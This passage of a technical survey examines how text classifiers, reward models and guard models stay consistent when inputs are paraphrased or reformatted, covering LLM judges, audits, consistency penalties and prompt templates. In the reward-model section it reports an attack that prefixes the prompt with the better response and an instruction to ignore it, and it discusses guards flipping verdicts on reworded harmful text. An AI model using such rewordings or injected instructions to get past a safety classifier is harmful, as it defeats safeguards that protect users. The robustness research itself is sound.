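Many researchers also set the similarity threshold too low. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set theirs at 0.98 for whole sentences and 0.9 for swapped words, where TextFooler had used 0.5. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a common threshold of 0.80 in support of its reworded prompts, which averaged 0.93. Different embedding models produce different scores, so these numbers are not directly comparable, and a threshold means little until it is calibrated for the model in use. *Prompt Lottery* offers better evidence from a separate study in which people judged whether the reworded prompts set the same task.

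### Language models as judges

A language model can compare two texts more carefully than a similarity score can. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of original and edited texts, with three samples per pair. The rate of "same meaning" verdicts was 1.00 for formatting edits, 0.74 for word-level edits and 0.15 for a control group of edits that deliberately changed the content. The judge can evidently detect large changes, but the texts came from only six originals, so the rates for particular edits are rough. The judge also got an easy case wrong. When an edit turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", the verdict was "same meaning", but a classifier that sorts questions by type should give the two questions different labels.

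Pinneri and Louizos used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write paraphrases and to judge them. They validated the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs from STS-B, a benchmark on which people rated similarity from 0 to 5, and counted a rating of 4 or more as equivalent. Of the pairs the judge accepted, 64% were equivalent (its precision), and it accepted 57% of all equivalent pairs (its recall). Keeping only answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.98 raised precision to 92% (22 of 24 pairs) but lowered recall to 6.5%.

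Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) labelled 310 paraphrases by hand for *SPARTA*, a study of models that find the part of an image a query describes. When Qwen3-32B judged the paraphrases with a simple prompt, its recall was 0.96 but its precision was only 0.48. It accepted paraphrases that read like riddles, such as one that replaced "the sauce" with "the component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish". It also missed changes to capitals and final punctuation, which were errors only because the study required both to match, and most classification tasks wouldn't. With a better prompt, a rule for capitals and punctuation, and a similarity threshold, precision rose to 0.67 and recall fell to 0.85.

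Precision figures like these don't transfer to a different batch of copies, because precision depends on how many of the candidates were good in the first place. Let $g$ be the share of good copies before filtering, $a$ the share of good copies that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of bad copies that it accepts. After filtering, the odds that a copy is good are

$$\frac{g}{1-g} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

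On STS-B, Pinneri and Louizos's judge accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others. If 90% of a developer's copies are valid, filtering at those rates raises the share to 98%. Zinkovich and colleagues' figures imply that their judge, with the simple prompt, accepted 96% of the valid paraphrases and about 58% of the invalid ones, which would raise the share to only 94%. The second estimate is probably closer to what a developer should expect, because many of the non-equivalent pairs in STS-B have little in common, while a paraphraser's mistakes are usually close in meaning to the original. But attacks produced many of Zinkovich and colleagues' pairs, so those may be harder to judge than ordinary paraphrases.

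The filter achieves nothing if $a$ equals $b$, which could happen when the judge makes the same errors as the generator. A model that misses the sarcasm in a review will paraphrase it as sincere praise and then accept the paraphrase. A test on STS-B can't detect this because the generator didn't write those sentences.

Using a second judge helps. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a stricter filter that kept a paraphrase only if several models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, all accepted it. On a set of mathematics word problems, the share of paraphrases that people confirmed as equivalent rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. But a developer can't multiply the judges' error rates as if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and models from the same developer.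 *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge made correlated errors, and that combining them brought only small gains.

High agreement with people can also be misleading. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o judged 2,400 edited test items, and its verdicts agreed with human annotations 94% of the time. But if nearly all the edits are good, a judge that accepts everything will also agree with people nearly all the time. A better test is to plant bad copies and count how many the judge accepts, which measures $b$ directly. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does something similar for models that grade responses, rewriting some responses so that the correct verdict reverses and paraphrasing others so that it stays the same.

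### Relabelling the copy

Another check uses a classifier to label the copy instead of comparing meanings, and the developer keeps the copy if its label matches the original's. This directly tests whether the edit preserved the label, but it is only as reliable as the classifier is on the task. When Wang and colleagues had a language model label unedited texts, it matched the given labels on 95% of film reviews but only 67.5% of questions from TREC, a dataset of six question types. On TREC, the check would therefore discard about a third of the texts even if they were unedited.

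A language model's labels matched the existing labels for up to 72.8% of Wang's machine-written TREC questions, a higher rate than for the real questions. This is probably because language models write typical examples of a class, which are easy for another language model to label, and not because the rewriting corrected any labels. If so, the check tends to keep stereotyped copies and discard unusual ones.

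Checking the labels with the same classifier that the copies are supposed to fix is worse. In the earlier guard-model example, a classifier that follows the bullet rule labels every text without bullets as harmless. It would therefore discard every bullet-free copy of a harmful text, though these copies could have corrected the shortcut. It would keep every bullet-free copy of a harmless text, and training on those strengthens the shortcut.

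### Human audits

People can judge whether an edit preserved a text's label or its meaning, and early audits of TextFooler show that the two judgments can differ. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the attack, had people label a shuffled mix of originals and edited copies, with 100 copies from each of two datasets. The labels of original and copy agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 stood for "agree". TextFooler's copies averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack averaged 2.70. These results are compatible with the label agreement because an edit can change a review's meaning and still leave it negative. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) had people score content, fluency and sentiment separately.

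Morris and colleagues then tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The stricter filter will have removed some valid edits too, but much of the classifiers' apparent weakness came from invalid edits.

Edits written by people still need an audit. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to flip a classifier's prediction by changing words. Independent raters judged that only 58% of their successful edits kept the original sentiment, compared with up to 93% for the automated attack TextFooler.

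Auditors cannot reliably check every label, because some texts have no clear one. *PromptAug* (2025) reviewed machine-written examples of conflict by hand and found that humour and ambiguity were among the main sources of wrong labels. Small samples can also miss rare errors. If an auditor finds no errors in 100 randomly chosen copies, the true error rate could still be 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 35 copies, the number that annotators rated for each combination of benchmark and edit type in *Brittlebench*, it could be 8%.

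### How bad copies add up

Low error rates matter because a developer usually makes several copies of each text. Suppose that 5% of edits change the label, independently of one another, and that each text gets four edits. The chance that all four copies are good is $0.95^4 \approx 0.815$, so about 18.5% of the sets contain a bad copy. In general the share is $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$, for an error rate $\epsilon$ and $k$ copies:

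| Edits that change the label | Sets with a bad copy, 4 copies each | Sets with a bad copy, 10 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| 8% | 28.4% | 56.6% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A paraphraser that gets a sarcastic review wrong once will probably get it wrong all four times. If errors clustered completely, only 5% of the sets would be affected, but every copy in them would be wrong.

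### What a bad copy does to the penalty

A consistency penalty increases when a classifier correctly labels an edited copy whose true label has changed. Suppose a classifier labels every text correctly and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the flip rate. With independent errors at the rates above, the penalty is $0.05\lambda$ if the flip rate is the fraction of edits that change the predicted label, and $0.185\lambda$ if it is the fraction of texts with at least one such edit.

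Now suppose that all the bad copies come from dropped negations. A second classifier ignores negation and mislabels 3% of the training texts as a result. Its penalty is zero, so its total is 0.03. Training favors this worse classifier once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6 for the rate over edits, or about 0.16 for the rate over texts. If the bad copies had many unrelated causes, ignoring one feature would reduce the penalty much less.

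The effect on a single pair is easier to see with probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability of "harmful" that the classifier gives to a harmful original, and $q$ the probability it gives to a bad copy, which is actually harmless. With cross-entropy on the original and a squared penalty, the loss is

$$-\ln p + \lambda (p-q)^2$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $q$ is $-2\lambda(p-q)$, which is negative while $q$ is below $p$. Training therefore raises $q$ until it equals $p$, and the classifier ends up classifying the harmless copy as harmful. No other term in the loss counteracts this, because the copy has no label of its own.

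Suppose the training data also include a correctly labelled text that the network can't distinguish from the copy. This adds $-\ln(1-q)$ to the loss. By symmetry the minimum has $q = 1-p$, and setting the derivative to zero gives, for $\lambda \ge 0.5$,

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4/\lambda}}{4}$$

The classifier gives the harmful text a probability of 0.81 at $\lambda = 1$ but only 0.55 at $\lambda = 10$. Both texts keep the correct label at a threshold of 0.5, but a guard model that blocks messages only above 0.9 would let the harmful one through.

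Pinneri and Louizos use a different penalty, which pulls the score of every text in a set towards a shared target. Suppose four good copies score 0.95 and a bad one scores 0.05. If the target is the mean, 0.77, the penalty pulls the four good scores down. If it is the median, 0.95, the good scores stay where they are, but the penalty still pulls the bad copy's score up towards 0.95. Discarding the outlier automatically is also risky, because a good copy that has exposed a shortcut would produce the same scores, and someone has to read the copy to tell the two cases apart.

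## Training on edited copies and penalising disagreement

A developer who has a set of edited copies can train on them in two ways. Data augmentation adds each copy to the training set with the label of its original:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \ell\big(f(e(x)), y\big)\Big]$$

The consistency penalty introduced earlier adds to the training loss $\lambda$ times the average disagreement between the classifier's outputs on a text and on its copies. It does not use labels for the copies.

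Suppose a guard model gives a harmful text a 0.9 probability of being harmful and gives its edited copy 0.6. With cross-entropy, augmentation adds $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ to the loss for the copy, whatever the original's score, and training raises the copy's score. A penalty on disagreement depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it would be zero if both texts scored 0.3, even though both predictions would be wrong. Training can also close the gap by lowering the original's score, which makes that prediction worse.

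### Why augmentation can leave a shortcut in place

In the earlier guard-model example, bullets appear in 90% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones, and wording gives the right label 85% of the time. Suppose the developer makes a bullet-free copy of every text that has bullets and trains on both the originals and the copies. Half of the texts without bullets are now harmful, so the absence of bullets no longer predicts the label. But the bulleted originals are still in the training set, and 90% of them are harmful.

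The classifier with the lowest cross-entropy therefore labels every bulleted text harmful and classifies the rest by wording. If the association reverses, its accuracy is 47.5%, compared with 10% for a classifier trained without copies and 85% for the wording rule. Removing the bullets still flips its prediction on 11% of the original texts.

The developer can fix this by also adding bullets to the texts that lack them, so that every text appears in both versions and bullets are equally common in both classes. With a consistency penalty of large enough weight, the developer only needs to remove bullets, because the penalty compares two versions of the same text and any reliance on bullets increases it. This helps when an edit is hard to reverse. For example, a language model can paraphrase a forum post, but it can't easily turn a polished text into one that a particular forum user might have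 written.

### Choosing a distance

Methods differ in how they measure the gap between two outputs. Some compare probabilities. Others compare log-odds, which are also called logits. The table gives four distances for the pair above and for a pair of very confident predictions:

| Distance between original and copy | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.999 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference in log-odds | 3.21 | 5.34 |
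| Absolute difference in log-odds | 1.79 | 2.31 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | 0.226 | 0.0067 |
| Absolute difference in probability | 0.30 | 0.009 |

Comparing the size of the numbers across rows means little, since $\lambda$ can rescale them. The important difference is that the second pair is the larger disagreement under the two log-odds distances but negligible under the other two. If a guard model blocks messages scoring above 0.5, the second gap is harmless, and a log-odds penalty trains the model to close it unnecessarily. But if the model blocks only above 0.995, that gap determines whether the message gets through.

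KL divergence also depends on the order of the two outputs. It is 0.226 with the original as the reference and 0.311 with the copy as the reference.

A squared-difference penalty is more sensitive to bad copies than an absolute-difference penalty. Its slope grows with the gap, so the pairs that are furthest apart affect training most. These include copies whose label has changed and which the classifier has correctly separated from their originals. The slope of an absolute difference is the same for every gap, which limits the influence of any one bad copy.

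### Averaging over edits

Even without a shortcut, training on several versions of each text can make the result less dependent on which version the developer collected. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, proved this for transformations that form a mathematical group. Such a set includes doing nothing, an inverse for every transformation, and the combined effect of any two transformations applied in turn. For example, doing nothing and toggling a text's final full stop (removing it if it is there and adding it if it isn't) form a group, because toggling twice restores the original.

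Let $g$ be a transformation drawn at random from the group, $h(x)$ any number computed from a text, such as its loss, and $\bar h(x)$ the average of $h$ over all versions of $x$. Exact invariance means that transforming the data leaves its distribution unchanged, so each version of a text is as common as the others. Under this condition $\bar h$ has the same mean as $h$, and

$$\operatorname{Var} h(X) = \operatorname{Var} \bar h(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}_g h(gX)\big]$$

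Suppose there are two texts, each with and without a full stop, and all four versions are equally common. The losses are 0.8 and 0.6 for the first text and 0.4 and 0.2 for the second, so the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.05. Averaging the losses for each text gives 0.7 and 0.3, which have the same mean but a variance of 0.04. The difference of 0.01 is the variance between versions of the same text, which averaging removes. Averaging reduces the variance of the gradients used in training in the same way, so the trained classifier varies less from one sample of data to another.

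The gain equals the variation that averaging removes, and copies that a network already treats alike barely reduce the variance. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend transformations whose effects vary a lot.

Exact invariance fails when the training data contain a shortcut. If bullets are more common in harmful texts, adding or removing them changes how often bullets and the harmful label occur together. Averaging then changes the mean as well as the variance. Chen and colleagues count this change as bias and show that it can outweigh the gain from lower variance. But they measure bias against the distribution of the training data, and a developer removing a shortcut wants to depart from that distribution. Their theorem explains why augmentation helps with limited data but offers little guidance on shortcuts.

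Paraphrases don't form a group because, as noted earlier, paraphrasing can't be undone. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model that repeatedly paraphrases its own output tends to settle into a stable cycle of texts. If the original lies outside that cycle, further paraphrasing won't bring it back. A model's paraphrases also differ in style from the texts people write, so paraphrasing changes the distribution of texts. Averaging over several paraphrases still gives a steadier number than using one at random, but its mean isn't guaranteed to match the mean for the originals.

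### Why a penalty can beat augmentation

A penalty can make better use of the same copies. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared the two approaches for linear regression with $d$ features, $N$ labelled examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The edits change the inputs in $d_{\text{aug}}$ independent directions, none of which affects the true answer. If training forces the model to treat originals and copies identically, which amounts to an infinite $\lambda$, the expected excess error is

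$$\frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

With augmentation it is

$$\frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the edits. The constraint removes the irrelevant directions from the problem, leaving fewer coefficients to estimate. Augmentation still has to learn from noisy labels that those directions don't matter. With 30 features, 50 examples, unit noise and edits that disturb 25 directions, the error is 0.1 under the constraint and between 0.1 and 0.6 under augmentation.

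An infinite weight on the penalty is right only if every edited copy keeps its label. In a simulation where some edits changed the correct answer, a weight of 3.2 worked best, and the penalty still beat augmentation. Yang, Dong and colleagues also found that the penalty beat augmentation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their exact formulas hold only for linear models, so whether they explain results for text classifiers needs to be tested.

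### Counterfactual logit pairing

In an early test on text, the penalty had a clear advantage, but only for the edits used in training. Garg and colleagues wanted toxicity classifiers to give the same output when one identity term replaces another. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, penalises the absolute difference in log-odds between a comment and one randomly swapped copy. They trained small convolutional networks with 35 identity terms and kept 15 others for testing, three of which were two-word phrases.

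They measured the average difference in predicted toxicity between short non-toxic comments and their swapped copies:

| Training | Gap on trained terms | Gap on held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 |

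The strongest penalty almost eliminated the gap on trained terms but cut it by only a sixth on held-out ones. The network had learned to treat particular words as interchangeable. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of identity terms was 0.87 after training with the strongest penalty, against 0.25 without it. Little in the training pushed the embeddings of words outside the training list towards this cluster.

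Overall performance hardly changed. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But on comments that mention identity terms, the penalised classifiers recognised more of the non-toxic comments and missed more of the toxic ones. The classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary one had missed. An author judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, where swapping the group changes the label.

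Garg and colleagues' rule of thumb, which requires equal outputs only for non-toxic comments, did not prevent this. With the rule in place and $\lambda = 1$, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The penalty affects toxic comments even when they are excluded from it, because all comments share the same word embeddings. Once the network treats two words alike in harmless sentences, it treats them nearly alike in insults.

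### Consistency on unlabelled text

A penalty on disagreement needs no labels, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled texts. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) combined ordinary training on a few labelled texts with a penalty on many unlabelled ones. They made the copies mainly by back-translation through French. The penalty was the cross-entropy between the output on the original and the output on the copy, which differs from KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the copy. They held the output on the original fixed, so the penalty only moved the copy's output towards the original's.

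With only 20 labelled film reviews, the method cut the error of BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, from 11.72% to 4.78%. The same model trained on all 25,000 labelled reviews had an error of 4.51%. Extra pretraining on unlabelled reviews reduced the error to 6.50% without the method and 4.20% with it, the best result. On five-star Yelp ratings, the method reduced the error of the model with extra pretraining only from 32.39% to 32.08%. Pretraining and the method both use unlabelled text, so their benefits overlap, and a model with far more pretraining than BERT would probably gain less from the method.

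Xie and colleagues explain the gains by grouping texts that edits can turn into one another, as in the earlier argument about permitted edits. One labelled text then settles the label of its whole group. If $P_i$ is the share of texts in group $i$, the chance that $m$ labelled examples leave a new text's label undetermined is

$$\sum_i P_i (1-P_i)^m$$

With ten equal groups and 20 labelled texts, this is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If more varied edits merge the ten groups into two, one for each label, it falls to about one in a million. But the argument assumes that edits are reversible and never change the label. As with the loose synonyms earlier, a single label-changing edit can join a harmful group to a harmless one.

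Poor edits can make a classifier worse. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) applied the method to a task about evidence in scientific articles. Back-translation lowered the F1 score by 7.5 points relative to ordinary training, probably because the translation models had not seen scientific text. Replacing random words raised it by 6 points. On the other tasks, penalising disagreement on the labelled texts alone gave between 20% and 48% of the improvement available from the full unlabelled set.

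These experiments show that a consistency penalty can replace many labels. They provide little evidence about shortcuts because they measured accuracy on ordinary test data, which would contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

### Reward models trained on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tested robustness with their benchmark, reWordBench, which applies 28 transformations to the prompts and responses in RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models. Some transformations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a random web address. Others imitate natural noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. The benchmark measures how often a reward model still ranks the better response first.

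Ten leading reward models from late 2024 were tested on 28 transformations of a benchmark. One model's accuracy fell from 87% to 44% when the prompt began with a copy of the better response and an instruction to ignore it. Another's fell from 95% to 73% on mathematics when the two responses' answer formats were swapped. In the original benchmark, correct solutions always put the answer in a LaTeX box and incorrect ones always put it under a heading, so a model could score well by relying on the format. Among the seven models that score each response separately, the most accurate on the original data lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

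Wu and colleagues then trained three reward models of their own from the same Llama 3 model, using human ratings of chatbot responses. The first had only the original responses. The second also had a paraphrase of each response with the same rating $s$. The third had a consistency penalty in place of the extra ratings:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the model's score, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase of response $y$, and $\alpha$ is 10.

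Augmentation with a squared loss already contains a weak version of this penalty. If $m$ is the average of the scores $r$ and $\tilde r$ for the response and its paraphrase, then

$$(r-s)^2 + (\tilde r-s)^2 = 2(m-s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r-\tilde r)^2$$

Relative to the accuracy term, the weight on disagreement is a quarter, compared with 10 in the regularised model. One would therefore expect augmentation to land somewhere between the other two, and mostly it does:

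| Subset | Training | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, edited | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| | Augmented | 93.0% | 80.8% | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| | Regularised | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Hard chat | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| | Augmented | 67.5% | 54.6% | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| | Regularised | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
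| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| | Augmented | 79.8% | 72.6% | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| | Regularised | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| | Augmented | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| | Regularised | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 |

The smaller drop overstates the regularised model's improvement, because a model can also reduce its drop by being less accurate on unedited inputs. On ordinary chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from better accuracy on edited inputs and 3.1 from worse accuracy on unedited ones. On safety, the regularised model had a smaller drop but was less accurate than the standard model on both kinds of input. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

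Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often a deployed model will receive inputs like the edited ones. On these figures, the regularised model is more accurate overall on ordinary chat if more than about 42% of inputs are edited. The break-even point is 54% for hard chat and 35% for reasoning. But some of the accuracy lost on unedited inputs may have come from shortcuts, like the answer formats. If so, losing it would not reduce accuracy outside the benchmark.

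Training on paraphrases transferred to other edits. In every subset, the regularised model had the smallest drop on the 27 other transformations, and a larger $\alpha$ made it more robust to the misleading prompts described above. But the drop on paraphrases barely changed for hard chat and slightly increased for reasoning. If the other gains came from learning to ignore paraphrasing, we would expect this drop to shrink. The penalty may instead discourage sensitivity to wording in general, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

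The regularised reward model also chose somewhat better responses when Wu and colleagues used it to improve a chatbot. In one test, the chatbot wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. In another, they trained the chatbot on responses picked this way. Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, preferred the regularised reward model's results to the standard one's in up to 59% of cases.

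Language-model judges tend to favour long responses, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The regularised model won 58% and 57% of the comparisons when picking responses, but only 52% when the chatbot had trained on its choices. With 100 to 250 pairs per comparison, 52% is indistinguishable from an even split. The Llama model used as the judge had written the training paraphrases, so its judgements may have favoured the regularised model, and human judges would be needed to settle whether they did.

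### Agreeing on a target without labels

The methods above use labelled examples to constrain at least some of the outputs. Pinneri and Louizos instead trained existing guard models further without any labels. These guards could give very different scores to harmless refusals. One gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a 0.98 probability of being safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41.

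They scored each response and its filtered paraphrases with the guard, calculated one target $\hat p$ from the scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and trained the guard to reduce

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

They compared three ways of setting the target: the mean, the median, and their own skew-aware rule. This rule converts the scores to log-odds and uses the quartiles to detect a long tail. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, it sets a low target, such as the 25th percentile. If a few are much lower, it sets a high target, such as the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it sets the target slightly below the middle, such as at the 40th.

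Suppose five versions of a response get safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. In log-odds these are about −1.39, −1.10, −0.85, 1.39 and 2.94. The quartiles are −1.10, −0.85 and 1.39, and the measure of skewness is

$$\frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1} = \frac{1.39 - 1.10 + 1.69}{1.39 + 1.10} \approx 0.80$$

This is strongly positive, since its maximum is 1, so the skew-aware rule takes the 25th percentile:

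| Rule | Target | Scores that training raises | Scores that training lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| Skew-aware | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, a response that the guard mostly rated unsafe falls exactly on the boundary under the mean, but on the unsafe side under the median and the skew-aware rule.

The skew-aware rule is conservative, as Pinneri and Louizos call it, only for sets like this one. For the mirror image, with scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, it gives a target of 0.75, which is more lenient than the median (0.70) or the mean (0.50). In both cases the rule follows the majority of the versions. If the guard detected the harm in only two of the five, training teaches it to miss the harm in all of them.

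### The drift towards "safe"

Training with the mean produced the lowest flip rates for ambiguous responses, but it did so by pushing safety scores upwards. Afterwards, none of the larger guards scored any response at 0.25 or below. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses with human safety labels, fell by only about 1% on average, which suggests the guards were not classifying everything as safe, although they were moving in that direction.

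The absolute loss helps to explain the drift. It pulls every score towards the target with equal strength, however far away the score is. In the example with the mean as the target, training raises three scores and lowers two, so the net effect on a network that uses the same parameters for all texts is to raise scores. A set with a few low outliers would have the opposite effect, but such sets were probably less common. Before training, between 59% and 80% of the responses that a guard scored as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it scored as safe. At most 4.3% of the responses scored as safe had a paraphrase scored as unsafe.

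Nothing in the loss opposes the drift, since a guard that gives every text the same score has zero disagreement. Scores also drifted with the median, even though it balances the upward and downward pulls within a set. The larger guards were left with no low scores, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The lack of an anchor in the loss is therefore probably part of the cause. Adding a classification loss on some labelled responses, as Xie and colleagues did, would penalise a guard for giving every text the same score.

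### Flip rates and accuracy of the trained guards

The skew-aware rule avoided the drift and usually raised accuracy. The table gives flip rates over whole responses, at a cut-off of 0.5:

| Guard model | Flip rate, original scored unsafe | Flip rate, original scored safe | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% to 36.8% | 1.3% to 2.9% | 68.7% to 72.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% to 50.0% | 0.5% to 1.6% | 72.5% to 74.5% |
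| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% to 46.8% | 4.3% to 3.6% | 79.9% to 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% to 65.4% | 1.5% to 2.3% | 80.8% to 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% to 33.8% | 0.8% to 3.6% | 48.0% to 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% to 35.7% | 1.1% to 1.8% | 47.7% to 49.1% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, which Pinneri and Louizos report as a gain of about 2.5% relative to the starting accuracy. This gain is the best evidence that the method did more than make the guards consistent, because consistency alone doesn't raise accuracy. But ShieldGemma still got more than half of the benchmark wrong, so its greater consistency is of little use.

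Flip rates fell sharply for responses that the guards scored as unsafe, but rose for those scored as safe in five of the six guards. The overall effect depends on how many responses were in each category. For the larger LLaMA Guard, the flip rate fell by 9.1 points for unsafe responses and rose by about 1.1 points for safe ones. If the categories had stayed the same size and fewer than about one response in ten had been scored unsafe, the overall flip rate would have increased.

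The headline result, a reduction of about 58%, comes from a different calculation. Pinneri and Louizos divided responses into confidently unsafe (scores up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 and above), then averaged the three flip rates with equal weight. The average fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. This average can fall even if the guard's decisions don't change. Temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one constant, can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't change any labels. It still cut the average from 36.1% to 21.1% by moving responses between the three categories. The flip rates in the table don't have this problem, and they show a smaller and less even improvement.

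### Transfer to unseen styles

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on responses rewritten in four styles they had not requested for training: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains generalise, and their results mostly support this. Of the 18 flip rates, one for each of six guards in each of three categories, 14 fell. These included all six rates for confidently unsafe responses, one of which fell from 84.9% to 27.3%.

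Four rates rose. For confidently safe responses, the rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger LLaMA Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. For ambiguous responses, the larger Granite Guardian's rate rose from 68.9% to 72.0%. Even after training, every guard changed its verdict on more than half of the ambiguous responses for at least one rewriting. Some of the changes in either direction may come from responses moving between the three categories.

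A lower flip rate can also hide a new error. The larger LLaMA Guard, which gives higher scores to safer text, originally gave 0.26 to a statement that people with mental disabilities "should be secluded from society" but 0.87 to a version recommending separation "for their own protection". After training, the scores were 0.09 and 0.25, so the guard classified both versions as unsafe. Training also lowered the score for "Don't let anyone in." from 0.21 to 0.12 and for "Prevent any unauthorized access." from 0.90 to 0.44. This removed the second flip too, but the guard now classified two apparently harmless sentences as unsafe.

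## Prompt formats and label names when a language model is the classifier

Instead of training a separate classifier, many developers now put the text in a prompt, list the labels and ask a language model to choose one. The answer could then change with the wording of the instruction, the separators between parts of the prompt, the order of the options, the form of the answer (a letter, a word, a yes or no) or the names of the labels, although none of these should affect it.

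A template $t$ turns a text $x$ into a prompt and gives each label $c$ a wording. Let $s_t(x,c)$ be the log-probability that the model assigns to that wording, often divided by its number of tokens so that long names don't lose out. The probabilities are then

$$f_t(x)_c = \frac{e^{s_t(x,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_t(x,c')}}$$

A classifier is invariant to templates if $f_t(x) = f_{t'}(x)$ for any two templates $t$ and $t'$ in the family. This requirement applies to the labels, not the characters the model writes. If "harmful" is option A in one prompt and option B in another, a consistent model that classifies a text as harmful answers "A" to the first and "B" to the second.

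Changing the template affects every text at once. Suppose a new instruction lowers the log-odds of "harmful" by 1.5 for all texts. A text that scored 0.60 now scores 0.25, and every text that scored between 0.50 and 0.82 changes label. The developer can undo this uniform shift without training by adding 1.5 back to the log-odds. Adding a constant doesn't work if the template also changes how the texts rank.

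Invariance to prompt templates also does not stop a model from relying on shortcuts in the text. For example, a model could label every bulleted message as harmful whichever template is used.

### Early measurements

The first measurements were made on models several generations old. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2021) changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points just by reordering the examples in the prompt, and that Lu and colleagues (2022) found orders that reduced accuracy on sentiment and news topics to close to chance. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) cites several groups, including Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that details such as separators and capitalization could also change accuracy greatly.

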